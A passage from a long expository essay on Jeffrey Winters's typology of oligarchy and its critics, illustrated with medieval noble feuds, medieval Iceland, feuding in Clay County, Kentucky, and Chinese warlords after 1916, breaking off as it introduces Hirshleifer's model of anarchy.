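# Warring, ruling and civil oligarchies, and what lets armed oligarchs coexist

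## What an oligarch is and how the four types differ

Most reference works define oligarchy, from the Greek words for "few" and "rule", as government by a small minority. By the mid-fifth century BCE, the time of the poet Pindar, the Greeks were already classifying regimes by whether one person, a few or the many ruled, according to Simonton's *Classical Greek Oligarchy* (2018). About a century later, Aristotle defined oligarchy more by wealth than by number, as rule by the rich. Twentieth-century sociologists, following Vilfredo Pareto and Robert Michels, broadened the term again to include senior bureaucrats, party officials and opinion-makers, whether or not they owned much.

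Jeffrey Winters, a political scientist at Northwestern University, thinks the looser use of the term did harm. In *The Material Foundations of Oligarchy*, the first chapter of his book *Oligarchy*, Winters (2011) complains that scholars use the term everywhere but theorise it poorly, and that their accounts of Filipino, Russian and medieval oligarchs have very little in common. He returns to defining oligarchs by their wealth. He argues that a great fortune must be defended by force or others will take it, and that oligarchies differ mainly in who supplies the force. In a warring oligarchy, each oligarch defends his own holdings. In a ruling oligarchy, the oligarchs govern together and protect their property through a common body. In a sultanistic oligarchy, one strongman protects everyone's property at his discretion, and in a civil oligarchy, an impersonal state does so under law.

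### Oligarchs and elites

Winters defines oligarchs as "actors who command and control massive concentrations of material resources", which they can use to defend or increase their personal wealth or to keep an exclusive social position. He defines oligarchy as "the politics of wealth defense by materially endowed actors". Peter Hägel quotes both definitions in his review of the book for La Vie des idées (2012) and says their simplicity makes comparison easier. They do apply well to settings as different as a Bronze Age chiefdom and a hedge fund.

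An oligarch must personally command the resources. The manager of a public pension fund is not an oligarch, however large the fund, because the manager cannot spend it on defending a private fortune. An owner who could use the resources qualifies even without doing so. In an interview published as FORO's *Beyond Elites* (2025), Winters describes some oligarchs as quite passive people who let others spend the time and money on politics.

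Wealth defence is anything oligarchs do to stop others, such as mobs, rivals or tax offices, from taking their fortunes. Winters treats it as the one political goal that all oligarchs share.

According to Meilaender's review *Winters, Oligarchy* (*The Medieval Review*, 2012), the oligarchs Winters has in mind usually make up a tenth of one per cent of a population or less. Winters also measures how concentrated wealth is by comparing a society's wealthiest members with an ordinary one. Prospect's review of his later book *The Blind Spot* reports that the 600 richest Romans were on average 16,000 times wealthier than ordinary people in the empire, and that the equivalent figure for the United States in 2024 was 136,000. These ratios do not show what kind of power oligarchs have, since the American oligarchs are relatively richer but do not command legions. Winters uses the four types to distinguish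 these kinds of power.

Winters separates oligarchs from elites by the source of their power. An elite is anyone far more powerful than an average citizen because of office, status, following or skill. His examples in the interview are Gandhi and Martin Luther King, whose power came from the admiration of millions, and unelected figures such as dictators, drug cartel heads and warlords. An oligarch's power comes from wealth and doesn't depend on votes or admirers. The two groups overlap. A billionaire who wins the presidency is both, and so is an official who uses the office to become enormously rich. In *Who will tame the oligarchs?* (2011), an essay on Indonesia, he argues that the country had elites but no oligarchs under Dutch colonial rule, and that its modern oligarchs first arose under Suharto, who ruled until 1998. Its ethnic Chinese tycoons have mostly been oligarchs shut out of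 the elite.

The warlord on that list is hard to classify. In the 2011 book, warlords are the standard example of warring oligarchs, but in the 2025 interview a warlord is an elite. One man can be both if his position comes from commanding fighters and his fortune comes from land or tribute. It then becomes hard to tell whether he is defending his position or his fortune, and critics have pressed Winters on this point.

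### Three threats and three questions

In *Ruling Oligarchies*, the third chapter of his book, Winters (2011) sorts threats to a fortune by direction. Threats from below come from people without property, who may revolt, steal or vote for redistribution. Lateral threats come from other oligarchs, whether one predatory neighbour or a whole group from abroad, and Winters counts them among the greatest dangers oligarchs have faced since the earliest stratified societies. Threats from above come from a ruler or a state stronger than any single oligarch.

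An oligarch who disarms in favour of a strong state gets help against rivals and rebels, but he also creates a power that can take everything he has. Winters's account of the modern state, in the essay *Oligarchy and Democracy* (2011), centres on this exchange. Before the modern state, an oligarch had only a property *claim*, which was good for as long as he could defend it, and every large gain in wealth meant more spending on castles, militias and weapons. The state turned claims into property *rights*, and in return oligarchs gave up their arms and submitted, at least in theory, to the same law as everyone else. The bargain was worth taking only if those rights protected an oligarch's property from the state as well as from his neighbours.

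The four types differ in whether the oligarchs supply force themselves, whether they act separately or jointly, and whether anything restrains them. Winters calls unrestrained oligarchs "wild" and restrained ones "tamed". A strongman can tame oligarchs, and so can institutions or laws.

| Type | Who holds the weapons | Who rules | Main threat to the oligarchs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warring | Each oligarch, for himself | Each oligarch, over his own land and people | Other oligarchs (lateral) | Feudal lords in Europe after the fall of Rome |
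| Ruling | The joint government, often through hired force; in unstable cases the members still hold their own | A body of oligarchs, usually with rotating offices | One another (lateral), including a member who tries to rule alone | Venice |
| Sultanistic | One strongman | The strongman, in person | The strongman and the people close to him (above) | Indonesia under Suharto |
| Civil | An impersonal state | Officials under law, elected or not | Taxation by the state (above) | The United States |

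These are ideal types, and real cases fall between them. The word "warring" is slightly misleading, because the type is defined by each oligarch holding his own arms and defending his own property. *Power politics* (Mietzner, 2012) summarises it as one in which oligarchs generally fight one another, but two lords with castles on facing hills still form a warring oligarchy in years when neither attacks.

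Reviewers differ on how many variables define Winters's four types. Hägel reads the scheme as a two-by-two grid, based on whether politics runs through collective institutions or through persons and whether oligarchs can use violence. Armed oligarchies are warring if they lack common institutions and ruling if they have them, while disarmed oligarchies are sultanistic if they depend on a person and civil if they depend on institutions. Meilaender lists wild versus tamed as a separate variable. Three yes-or-no variables would allow eight combinations, so some of the four types must cover more than one. Ruling oligarchy is the broadest, including both Venice, whose oligarchs gave up much of their private force, and the American Mafia's commission, whose members gave up none. Meilaender reports that Winters thinks the armed version is much less stable, which makes the degree of disarmament the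 most important thing to know about any particular ruling oligarchy.

### What it means to be armed

Winters describes warring oligarchs as "directly armed and personally engaged" in violence, which fits a chieftain with a sword better than a rich man who pays others to fight. Under an exact test, an oligarch is armed if he can personally order the use of force without another power holder's agreement, regardless of who carries or owns the weapons.

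Whether an oligarch is armed, in the sense that counts for wealth defence, depends as much on his surroundings as on what he has. A magnate's bodyguards can use force against an intruder at his door, but if a rival seizes one of his factories by fraud, he goes to court, because guards who stormed the building would meet the police. His guards can use force only where the state allows it, so he is not armed in this sense. The same man with the same guards would be armed in a province where the police have stopped coming.

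A general who may use troops only on orders is not armed either, because someone else has to agree first. His power comes from his office, so on this account he is an elite rather than an oligarch. Whether a commander counts as armed depends on whom the soldiers would in fact obey, which can change while the regulations stay the same. Hägel quotes Winters on the end of the Roman Republic, when men like Julius Caesar "gained personal and private command over large segments of Rome's legions". A commander with that kind of control is armed, and if he is also very rich, he is an armed oligarch.

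A landowner who pays a militia is armed even if he has never fired a shot, because he can order it to fight without anyone else's approval. Winters uses "armed" in this sense when he writes that oligarchs in the Philippines and parts of Latin America "are armed and can set their militias on each other", and contrasts them with Indonesia's, who were disarmed from the start. His scale in *Ruling Oligarchies*, however, runs from fully armed, through hiring force and partly disarming, to full disarmament in exchange for guarantees, so an oligarch who hires his fighters is already less than fully armed. This makes sense because a militia captain who could refuse an order, or sell his services to a neighbour, has power of his own, and the landowner needs his agreement. The landowner stays armed as long as he can find a new captain more easily than the captain can find a new employer.

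### A regime or a project

Aristotle counts oligarchy among the unjust regimes, in which rulers govern for their own advantage. In Meilaender's account, he first classifies these regimes by the number of rulers. Tyranny is the unjust rule of one, oligarchy of the few, and democracy of the many. Almost immediately, though, he drops number and describes oligarchy as the rule of the wealthy. The conflict between rich and poor becomes the central problem of the city, and the best most cities can hope for is a mixed constitution in which neither class dominates.

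Winters keeps the emphasis on wealth but does not treat oligarchy as a type of regime. For him it is "a material project", the defence of property, which people can pursue under many kinds of government. An oligarch need not hold office. Indonesia after 1998 has free elections and oligarchs whom the law cannot restrain, which Winters calls "criminal democracy". Singapore has no democracy but protects property through strong, impartial courts, which he calls "authoritarian legalism". The United States has both elections and secure property. Winters concludes that restraining oligarchs and holding elections are separate achievements.

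Winters accepts that oligarchy and democracy can conflict. In the *FORO* interview he says that when Latin American voters have used democracy to threaten large fortunes, democracy has usually been the first thing lost, and has returned once the oligarchs felt safe. Meilaender quotes the book's shorter version, "No protections, no democracy".

Because Winters defines oligarchy as a project rather than a regime, his definition does not separate a ruling class that sincerely believes the rich deserve to govern from one that only wants its estates left alone. Meilaender observes that Aristotle cares most about who rules and whose idea of justice prevails, which makes Aristotle's conception the more political one. But Winters's definition lets him follow the same people through a change of regime. Virtually none of Suharto's oligarchs fell with him. Under a theory that classifies countries by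 constitution, Indonesia would have had a new system in 1998, but Winters saw the same men adapting to new rules.

### What critics dispute

Hägel's main complaint in La Vie des idées is that Winters assumes the motive he ought to demonstrate. Wealth and power were intertwined in all the early cases of warring oligarchy, which include chiefdoms in the Thy region of Denmark, the Wanka warlords of pre-colonial Peru, the Hawaiian Islands and the ancient Irish Celts. But a chief who gathers cattle and land to feed fighters and stay alive has a different motive from an owner who gathers fighters to keep his cattle. Hägel says that Winters knows about this difficulty but settles it by assumption, and that it arises again with the rise of Suharto in Indonesia and Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore.

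The objection is a good one, but it weakens the theory's predictions more than its sorting of oligarchies into types. Without knowing what the lords wanted, a historian can often establish whether each had his own troops, whether they met in a council and whether a stronger ruler could overrule them. The predictions are weaker because they depend on motive. A man who wants only to keep his fortune should accept disarmament once somebody offers a reliable guarantee, whereas a man who wants power for itself may refuse even the best guarantee.

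Winters has published a reply to a related criticism, though not to this one. The political theorist John McCormick had cited scholarship that finds a real democratic element in republican Rome. In his *Response to John McCormick's review of Oligarchy* (2012), Winters answers that the poor took very little part, since the assembly place held at most 4,000 people for a citizen body of some five million. He adds that, whatever democracy meant in Rome or Athens, wealth kept moving upward while debt and poverty worsened among the plebs. This evidence shows that the rich did well, but not whether they did well because they were defending their wealth or for some other reason. Hägel makes a similar point about Athens. The poorer citizens there did not take the property of the rich, but the rich also paid heavily for the city's wars, which is odd if they governed to defend their fortunes.

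Hägel also asks when, under these definitions, a political system would *not* be an oligarchy. If the only answer is a society without large differences of wealth, the label fits nearly every modern country, and readers learn little about any of them from it. He would reserve "civil oligarchy" for cases like Italy under Silvio Berlusconi, who used his corporate empire to become prime minister and then used the office to protect the empire. For democracies in which the very rich "merely" gain control over their own tax rates, he prefers the term "oligarchic elements". Some readers of Aristotle take a similar approach. In the collection *On Oligarchy*, Neill uses the Greek idea of a corrupted regime to identify informal oligarchic features of modern democracies, such as expensive campaigns and the power of lobbyists.

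Winters does answer the question, and in the way Hägel feared. He told *FORO* that history offers plenty of societies without great fortunes, and that those societies had no oligarchs either. He has also described colonial Indonesia as having elites but no oligarchs. The concept therefore excludes some societies, but no country with billionaires. Calling the United States an oligarchy in this sense means only that it has very rich people who defend their wealth with some success. Much of the disagreement is over what "oligarchy" means. Hägel is right that the threshold is far too low if the word names a regime, but a low threshold is to be expected if it names the project of defending wealth. The types are more informative than the general term, because the claim that a country with billionaires is a *ruling* oligarchy can be false.

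In *Beyond Oligarchy?* (2014), Michele Ford and Thomas Pepinsky bring Winters together with his critics to examine how well ideas like his fit Indonesian politics. Bakker (2016) reviews their disagreements. Even the two chapters that defend an oligarchy thesis differ. Vedi Hadiz and Richard Robison describe a system that grew with capitalism, in which oligarchs form and maintain a collective interest, while Winters starts from individual oligarchs, who can act together but are never guaranteed to. Among the critics, William Liddle finds the focus on wealth too narrow and looks to the choices of key individuals. Pepinsky argues that policy varies in ways the interests of oligarchs cannot explain. Edward Aspinall objects that these accounts leave out ordinary people and their organisations, and Teri Caraway and Ford make a related case from the labour movement's campaigns over minimum wages.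 Winters, Hadiz and Robison grant that democracy can affect oligarchic rule but deny that competitive elections automatically weaken oligarchs.

Marcus Mietzner, another contributor, gives the most damaging example, Akbar Tandjung, who led Golkar, Suharto's old party, in the first years after the dictatorship. In *The Oligarchs*, a chapter of his later book on Indonesian presidents, Mietzner shows that Winters calls Akbar first a full oligarch, then a "middle oligarch" and finally a "minor oligarch". He attributes the inconsistency to Winters's definition, which includes people with *access* to wealth as well as those who control it. His own definition is stricter: an oligarch is someone who would not have political influence without personal wealth. Akbar's strength came from decades of work among the party's branches and committees, and the popularity he earned there attracted the donors.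 By Winters's own distinction, he looks like an elite with money. The stricter definition also matches the test for being armed, since a politician who needs a tycoon's agreement before he can spend depends on the tycoon much as a general depends on his orders.

Mietzner also disputes Winters's label for Indonesia as a whole since 1998, an "untamed ruling oligarchy". Winters describes its members as fully disarmed. Meilaender finds the analysis persuasive. Mietzner, who knows the country far better, finds little evidence that oligarchs rule it, and complains that parties, Muslim organisations, unions and the press appear in the book only where oligarchic money has reached them. The case also fits the typology poorly. Indonesia's oligarchs have no weapons to pool and no governing council of their own, but they compete in the same elections. By the three questions they are disarmed, separate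 and wild, and Winters has no type for that combination.

According to Hägel, Winters acknowledges that he has not explained theoretically when and why the different types rise and decline. Hägel suggests borrowing from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites accept mass democracy more readily once their fortunes shift from immobile assets to mobile ones, which are harder to redistribute. Their argument concerns the threat elites face from the masses, so it does not explain why two landowners, each with a private army, would leave one another alone.

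## Warring oligarchy: owners who defend themselves with their own arms

No higher power is strong enough to protect warring oligarchs or to stop them. Koppelman (2011), in *Winters on Oligarchy*, calls warring oligarchy the most primitive of the four types. It depends on who holds the arms, not how often they fight, so people easily confuse it with other kinds of disorder.

### What the type is not

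Warring oligarchs fight over a village, a toll or an inheritance, and the loser normally keeps the rest of his estate. A civil war is fought over one government and usually ends when one side captures it or the sides agree to share it. Both kinds of fighting can go on in the same place at the same time. Kaminsky (2002), in *The Noble Feud in the Later Middle Ages*, thinks that quarrels between lords probably made up most of the fighting in what nineteenth-century writers named the Hundred Years War. In Poitou, a lord's choice between the English and French kings tended to follow the location of his main estate, and some families made sure to have a member on each side.

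Warring oligarchs recognise some of each other's property even while they fight over the rest. A lord might dispute one mill with his neighbour while both accepted that the rest of the manor was the neighbour's. Salter and Young (2023), in *The Medieval Constitution of Liberty*, describe medieval Europe as fractured but not anarchic, because kings, nobles and churchmen held rival claims to authority that checked one another. They are looking for the roots of Western liberty and say they are not trained historians, so their picture may be flattering. But the narrower point, that the lords had an order of property before they had a state to enforce it, does not depend on whether that order was good for anyone else.

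In *Warring Oligarchies*, the second chapter of his book, Winters (2011) argues that state collapse is only one way warring oligarchies arise. The two are easy to confuse because the best-known modern warlords, in Somalia, Sierra Leone and Liberia, appeared as governments fell apart. Jackson and Marten had already extended the word "warlord" to early twentieth-century China and the barons of medieval Europe. Winters welcomes this but thinks it does not go nearly far enough, since even the medieval barons followed the breakup of an earlier authority. He argues that warlords existed long before the first kingdoms and helped to found the first stratified societies, because they were the first people to claim private property and could keep others away from it. Later warlords did rise from broken empires, and receded again when new kingdoms formed.

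This argument is about sequence, so Hägel's objection that nobody has shown what the early chiefs wanted does little to weaken it. Whatever their motives, chiefs with fighters and stores of wealth could exist before there was any state to collapse. Historians of medieval Europe have a similar dispute. Some trace the lords' powers to Roman or Carolingian offices that passed into private hands, and others to castle-holders who took what they could around the year 1000. Kaminsky thinks the answer matters little for the later Middle Ages, because by then the lords treated their powers as property.

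In a review in La Vie des idées, Hägel also complains that almost all the research behind the medieval part of Winters's chapter predates the work that took apart the old idea of "feudalism". Later research on what lords thought they were doing when they attacked one another helps to fill that gap.

### The rules of the noble feud

Nobles in late medieval Germany feuded so openly that foreigners could hardly believe it. A Roman cardinal concluded that all Germany was a gang of bandits. In *The Feud in Early Modern Germany*, Zmora quotes the diplomat and memoirist Philippe de Commynes, who wrote that a man with a single valet would defy a city or even a duke, because he could retreat to a small castle on a rock where he had twenty or thirty horsemen.

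Historians long agreed with the cardinal, but in 1939 the Austrian historian Otto Brunner argued in *Land and Lordship* that the feud was a lawful way of pursuing a claim, provided the noble followed the accepted procedure. He had to try for a peaceful settlement first, then send a letter of defiance well before he attacked. On Brunner's account, a chronicler who called a feuding noble a "brigand" meant only that the noble was in the wrong.

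Kaminsky distinguishes this kind of feud from the vendetta. Men of any class could pursue a vendetta, and it ended only when one party was dead or had paid compensation. In principle, only holders of lordship, including towns and church chapters as well as nobles, could feud over rights, and the feud ended when the attacker either got what he had claimed or failed to.

The rules he sets out come mainly from French custom, especially a treatise of 1283 by Philippe de Beaumanoir, but those in Brunner's German sources are much the same. The attacker had to declare publicly which of his rights the other side had violated. He then had to wait forty days so that everyone affected could prepare, although his opponent could strike him at once. He was supposed to damage his opponent's property until the opponent was willing to make peace, without killing anyone, destroying vines and trees or harming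 the house. The quarrel extended to relatives to the fourth degree, allies and subjects, but clergy, women, minors and crusaders were exempt. A man on the defending side could also withdraw by swearing before the relevant lord that he had never agreed to the offence and would not help. The lord then had to guarantee his safety.

The leaders could make peace at any time, and the peace bound everyone who did not expressly reject it. They ate and drank together, returned the letters of challenge, and each gave up all claims arising from the war. Nobody could sue afterwards over anything done within the feud. This may have been the most valuable rule for people who had to go on living beside one another, because it removed a grievance that the loser could have used to start the next war.

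Kaminsky says that feuding nobles often broke some or all of these rules, perhaps in most of their wars. Some modern scholars find no evidence for the ban on attacking a man's house and person. Around 1360 a French lord, Bouchart de Vendôme, attacked the lord of Loigny during the king's own war, when feuding was forbidden. The royal government repeatedly ordered him to stop, but he went on plundering. In 1361, when both lords had had enough, the king pardoned them without penalty. Another lord, Jourdain de l'Isle, answered charges of homicide, rape and robbery by saying that it had all happened in a war and that this was how people did things in his country. The king's judges hanged him, but for violating a royal safeguard rather than for making war.

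These cases show how far a feud could go, but not how many feuds there were. Kaminsky's best figure is the nearly 54,000 royal pardons from 1302 to 1568 that survive in one French archive. It is a loose guide, because kings used pardons for much else besides feuding. He quotes the French historian Philippe Contamine's admission that we know rather little about how common private wars were, and says this was still true a generation later.

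English law gave nobles no right to feud, yet the gentry fought "land wars" over property and inheritance from the fourteenth century to the seventeenth. A statute of 1352 classed riding out armed against another man to kill, rob or ransom him as a felony or a trespass. The historian John Bellamy wrote that no investigator had found even a few years of effective policing between 1290 and 1485. Many recent English historians think that landholders used force mainly to push an opponent into a mediated settlement. If so, fighting could stay limited without a legal right to fight, but only where neighbours expected an eventual settlement and the crown was too weak to punish the landowners.

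### Litigants or predators

Brunner treated the feuding noble as a kind of litigant who raided where a modern owner would sue. Gadi Algazi, in a German study of 1996, described him as a racketeer. Lords claimed to protect their peasants in return for rents and services, and Algazi compared this to the protection Mafia bosses sell, because the lords themselves were the danger. Feuds kept the arrangement going because lords fought by burning and robbing one another's villages, so the peasants suffered nearly all the damage and needed a protector all the more. Algazi did not claim that the lords had planned this together, and Zmora summarizes his view of them as an uncoordinated cartel.

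Historians of Germany quickly objected to the model. They praised its sophistication but found serious problems, including a contradiction between its two halves. In the first half, the peasant's own lord is the threat, so the lord's protection amounts only to his own restraint. In the second, the threat comes from other lords, and a peasant who paid for protection against them got something of real value.

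Sharp (2022), in *Wars, Feuds, and Enmities*, a dissertation on Germany between 1350 and 1550, thinks the German scholars who followed Brunner were right to drop the old picture of pure anarchy but made the opposite mistake. By defining the feud through its rules, they almost reduced it to a "sanitized" war game. Sharp wants to put the violence back at the centre. He also notes that Brunner supported National Socialism and saw conflict as a permanent part of human life rather than something to overcome. He argues that later historians were uneasy with that view, and kept Brunner's concept of the feud by making feuding seem tamer than it was.

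Brunner's politics are a reason to read him warily, but they do not establish what a noble of 1450 was doing when he feuded. We cannot learn this from the letters of challenge either because, as Kaminsky points out, a feud was formally legitimate whether or not the claim behind it was true or sincere. A man who wanted his neighbour's cattle would have sent much the same letter as a man whose neighbour had stolen his. Kaminsky himself sees the feud as an appeal to God's judgement through force. He quotes the Duke of Brittany, who ended his 1373 challenge to the king of France with the wish that the stronger man should get what he wanted.

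The two descriptions conflict less when lords and peasants are considered separately. Between lords, a feud could work like a lawsuit, with notice, a limited claim and a binding settlement. For the peasants who lost crops and animals, it was robbery, and the lords' settlement gave them nothing back. A lord whose tenants lost their livestock lost income, which pressed him to settle, but he kept his life and his land. The rules reduced what oligarchs stood to lose by fighting, which probably helps to explain why they fought so often.

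### The ban of 1495

Rulers had tried to stop feuding before. In 1311 Philip IV of France prohibited it and called the custom a corruption. Within a few years, leagues of nobles, joined by townsmen and clergy, rose against his expansion of royal power, and his successors granted charters that again recognised the right to feud, subject in some regions to an inquiry into old custom. In Germany, emperors had issued peaces that lasted a few years or had merely regulated feuding. The Golden Bull of 1356, for example, required three days' notice of a feud.

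The Perpetual Peace, which the imperial diet at Worms adopted in 1495 under Maximilian I, permanently banned feuds throughout the Empire. The diet also created the Imperial Chamber Court, where nobles were supposed to take their claims instead. Anyone who broke the peace faced the imperial ban, which removed the protection of the law.

Nobles kept feuding after 1495. Götz von Berlichingen, the most famous feuding knight, fought the city of Nuremberg and the bishopric of Bamberg from 1512 to 1514. In 1522 another knight, Franz von Sickingen, led an army against the archbishop of Trier. The archbishop and two allied princes besieged Sickingen in his castle the next year, and he died of his wounds. The empire had no standing force to carry out the court's judgements, so enforcement depended on princes with artillery, who had their own reasons to want the knights disarmed. Lesser nobles could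 keep a castle and thirty horsemen, but by the 1520s a castle no longer protected its owner against a coalition of princes.

The legal side still mattered. The medievalist Alexander Patschovsky, whom Kaminsky quotes, argues that the German empire reached its modern constitution partly through the feud, as the territorial courts and the nobles' right to use force were gradually reconciled. Unlike a simple prohibition such as Philip IV's, the court of 1495 gave nobles another way to pursue claims they had previously pursued by raiding.

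### Iceland, from many chieftains to a few families

Medieval Iceland had no king to issue such a ban or princes to enforce it. From about 930, its free farmers met every summer at a general assembly, the Althing, which made law and held courts. Around three dozen chieftains led the assembly, 36 by tradition and 39 after a reform in the 960s. Every farmer had to attach himself to a chieftain, but he could choose which one and switch once a year.

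Medieval Iceland had no police force or army. A man who won his case had to enforce the judgement himself, with his chieftain's help. The courts' severest penalty was outlawry, which meant that anyone could kill the convicted man without penalty. Arbitrators settled many killings by setting a payment to the dead man's kin, which had to be large enough to keep the quarrel from starting again. Our picture of the early feuds comes largely from sagas written in the thirteenth century or later, so we don't know how many killings there were in the year 1000, but the laws do show what people expected to happen after one.

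Iceland fits the type imperfectly. A chieftaincy could be sold, shared or inherited, but the tithe law exempted it from assessment on the ground that it was power, not wealth. An early chieftain could call out only the farmers who were willing to stay with him, so if being armed means being able to order force without another's agreement, he was barely armed. He looks more like one of Winters's elites than an oligarch. The Althing also makes Iceland hard to place on Hägel's grid, where armed men who share institutions make a ruling oligarchy, because the Icelanders shared laws and courts but had no common force.

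The chieftains became oligarchs later. After the tithe was introduced in the 1090s, the men who controlled churches kept much of the income, and a few families acquired one chieftaincy after another through purchase, inheritance or pressure. By the early thirteenth century about half a dozen families held nearly all of them, each dominating a whole region. A farmer who disliked his lord no longer had another within reach, and the neutral chieftains who had once arbitrated between rivals were disappearing.

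Historians call the next four decades the Sturlung Age, after one of the families. Its battles were the largest in Iceland's history, though small by European standards. In a country of perhaps fifty thousand people, more than two thousand men met at Örlygsstaðir in 1238, and about a hundred died at Haugsnes in 1246, the bloodiest battle of all. Much of the story comes from Sturla Þórðarson, himself a Sturlung, so his account calls for some caution about motives but less about who fought where.

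King Hákon of Norway used the quarrel. Leading Icelanders became his retainers and sought his support against their rivals, and some surrendered their chieftaincies to him. The heads of the great families found it easier to accept a distant king than one another. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders swore allegiance to the crown and agreed to pay tax, and in return the king promised them peace and their own laws.

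### Clay County, Kentucky

Koppelman reports that Winters also counts the Appalachian feuds of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries as warring oligarchy, because elites were fighting over mining and timber wealth. In the popular picture, by contrast, the feuds were fought by poor, isolated clans who distrusted the law and killed one another over trifles. Blee and Billings (1996), in *Violence and Local State Formation*, tested that picture on Clay County, Kentucky, one of the most notorious feuding counties. Three lawyers spent over 2,000 hours reading more than a thousand civil and criminal cases connected with the feud, and several hundred unrelated ones for comparison.

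The main feudists, the Garrards and the Whites, were among the richest people in Clay County. Their money came first from salt works run with slave labour, and later from land, timber and coal. In 1860 the county's ten wealthiest people had personal estates 53 times the county average. Both families also had political connections outside the county, as a Garrard had been governor of Kentucky and a White was Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

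The feuding families also went to court often. Fewer than half a dozen main families took part in the feud, yet in all but one of the years that Blee and Billings counted, they were parties to at least a fifth of the county's civil cases. In 1846, after a murder trial that set the two sides against each other, they were in 32 of 36 cases. In the 1890s the Whites were in 176 cases and the Garrards in 234, while the Johnsons, a large family of subsistence farmers in a remote part of the county, had been in only 37 in almost a century. About 86 per cent of the feudists' cases in the 1890s were over contracts, mostly debts. The feudists both ambushed and sued their rivals, as an English landowner in the fifteenth century might have done.

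The fighting began in the 1840s, when the salt business was in trouble and creditors were calling in loans. The governor sent the state militia to prevent an armed attack on the jail where the accused murderer was being held. For about half a century the feud was deadly but sporadic. It came close to open war only in the later 1890s, with arson, the assassination of a sheriff, and prisoners shot through the jail windows. Even neutral families began to carry guns.

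Blee and Billings link the change to a struggle over county government. The county was the most important unit of government in Kentucky, and its officeholders assessed and collected taxes. First a Garrard and then an ally of the Whites failed to hand over county taxes entrusted to them, and the county had to borrow from a bank that the Garrards controlled. The Whites held most of the offices. When the Garrards tried to pay their taxes with the county's own unpaid debts, a sheriff from the White family auctioned the bank's $875 safe to collect $100. Meanwhile, speculation in timber and minerals had raised land values more than fivefold between 1880 and 1891, making control of assessments worth much more. In December 1895 a Republican governor took office, which gave the Whites, who were Republicans, access to the militia and to pardons. Beverly White then defeated Gilbert Garrard for sheriff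 in 1898, and the county divided into armed camps.

The evidence on the courts is more mixed. In her study of the Hatfields and McCoys, the historian Altina Waller argues that people took up guns because the courts had failed them. Blee and Billings find that the courts in Clay worked reasonably well until the violence wrecked them. In 1899, fear drove the circuit judge out of the county. But they also find some bias. In the 1890s, the White side won 16 of the 20 known cases it brought against the Garrard side and settled the other four, while the Garrard side won six of the 11 it brought. The numbers are small, but the Garrards had some reason to expect less from the courts than the Whites did.

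The feud had limits even at its worst. Deed books from the autumn of 1899 record an apparently peaceful sale of property between members of opposing factions. In 1901, after a gun battle at the courthouse, a newly arrived county judge negotiated a truce that officially ended the feud, but sporadic killings continued well into the new century.

Clay County was never a pure warring oligarchy. A state government had authority over the feuding families, though it was distant and took sides, and they were fighting over an office the state had created. That office gave the winner deputies, tax rolls and the law's backing, so a family that lost it stood to lose more than one farm or lawsuit.

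### China after 1916

China's warlords began with far more force than any baron. When President Yuan Shikai died in June 1916, the army he had built split among his generals, and military governors across the country kept their provinces' troops and taxes for themselves. This is a clear case of the collapse that Winters thinks scholars overemphasise, and the warlords had armies before they had great fortunes. But many of them became enormously rich, and then had estates, mines, banks and opium revenue to protect.

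The early wars resembled feuds in some ways. Commanders opened hostilities by sending newspapers and other governors telegrams that listed the other side's offences. Bribes and defections decided many campaigns, and the 1920 war between the two leading cliques lasted little more than a week. A beaten general could usually retire with his money to a foreign concession in Tianjin, where his enemies could not reach him. Soldiers and civilians had no such refuge, and farmers paid for the wars because armies lived off the districts they crossed.

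Yet the fighting grew. About half a million men were under arms in 1916 and perhaps one and a half million by 1924, when the warring coalitions put several hundred thousand of them into the field, with railways, machine guns and a few aircraft. One reason the fighting grew was that foreign governments recognised whoever held Beijing as the government of China, which gave him the surplus from the customs service and the power to borrow abroad. One general, Cao Kun, became president in 1923 by bribing members of parliament. Even a governor who wanted only to keep his own province could not ignore Beijing, because a rival who held it could buy the arms to take the province.

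Few Chinese warlords fully controlled the armies they appeared to command, because their subordinates had troops of their own. In October 1924 one such subordinate, Feng Yuxiang, decided that year's war by turning back from the front and seizing Beijing from his own side. The Nationalists, who had their own army and party, took Beijing in 1928, and at the end of that year the ruler of Manchuria recognised their government. But they had absorbed many warlords without disarming them, and in 1930 several of these men fought the new government in a war bigger than any of the 1920s.

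### When limits gave way

In Iceland and Clay County, armed owners lived beside one another for decades with limited violence, and most of their quarrels were over specific claims. The fighting grew worse in Iceland after the chieftaincies merged into a few regional blocs, and in Clay County when one office became worth much more. The capital had a similar effect in China. Consolidation probably worsens fighting by removing neutral parties. Among forty lords, most have no stake in a quarrel between two and can arbitrate or shelter the loser, but among five, hardly anyone is neutral. A sheriff's office or a national capital probably worsens fighting because rivals cannot split it as they can a disputed pasture, and whoever gets it can use it against the rest.

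The pattern has exceptions. Clay County had only two main blocs from the 1840s onward, and they more or less coexisted for fifty years, so having few blocs cannot be enough to start a war. Both of its violent periods also followed a boom and a financial crash, and the evidence does not separate the effects of the crash from those of the struggle over offices. By the same reasoning, the contest over the French crown should have worsened local feuding in Poitou, yet the court registers show conflict between lords escalating after 1429, when that contest had become remote to the people there. China had large blocs from the start, so it provides little evidence about the effects of merging. One of its governors, Yan Xishan, also kept the mountain-protected province of Shanxi out of most of the wars for about a decade while his neighbours fought over Beijing.

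Germany is the hardest case for the pattern, because there the growth of a few large powers helped to end feuding. The difference may be that the princes became much more powerful than the knights. A prince who could take any castle in his territory had little reason to fight its owner as an equal, and could offer him a court and a salaried post. In Iceland no family ever got that far ahead of the others, and a king from overseas eventually ended the feuding.

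## When armed equals gain nothing by attacking

Iceland's chieftains had no superior for more than three centuries, and for most of that time they did not destroy one another. Economists and game theorists have studied when armed owners without a superior would have no reason to attack each other. In their models, they leave out honour, kinship and custom, and assume that owners care only about what they end up with. Feuding nobles had more complicated motives, but a custom against robbing one's neighbours is easier to keep up when nobody would gain by breaking it.

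### Land that pays for its own defence

The economist Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defines anarchy as a system in which people can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He thinks it is a spontaneous order that can last but is fragile. He applies the idea beyond lords, and a chapter version of the paper that went online in 2009 lists Chicago's Prohibition gangs, gold-rush miners holding off claim jumpers, and bull elephant seals fighting over females.

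In the model, each contender controls some land or another source of income. He devotes part of this resource to production and the rest to fighting, both to keep his land and to take more. If F₁ and F₂ are the fighting efforts of two contenders, the land divides between them in the ratio (F₁/F₂)ᵐ.

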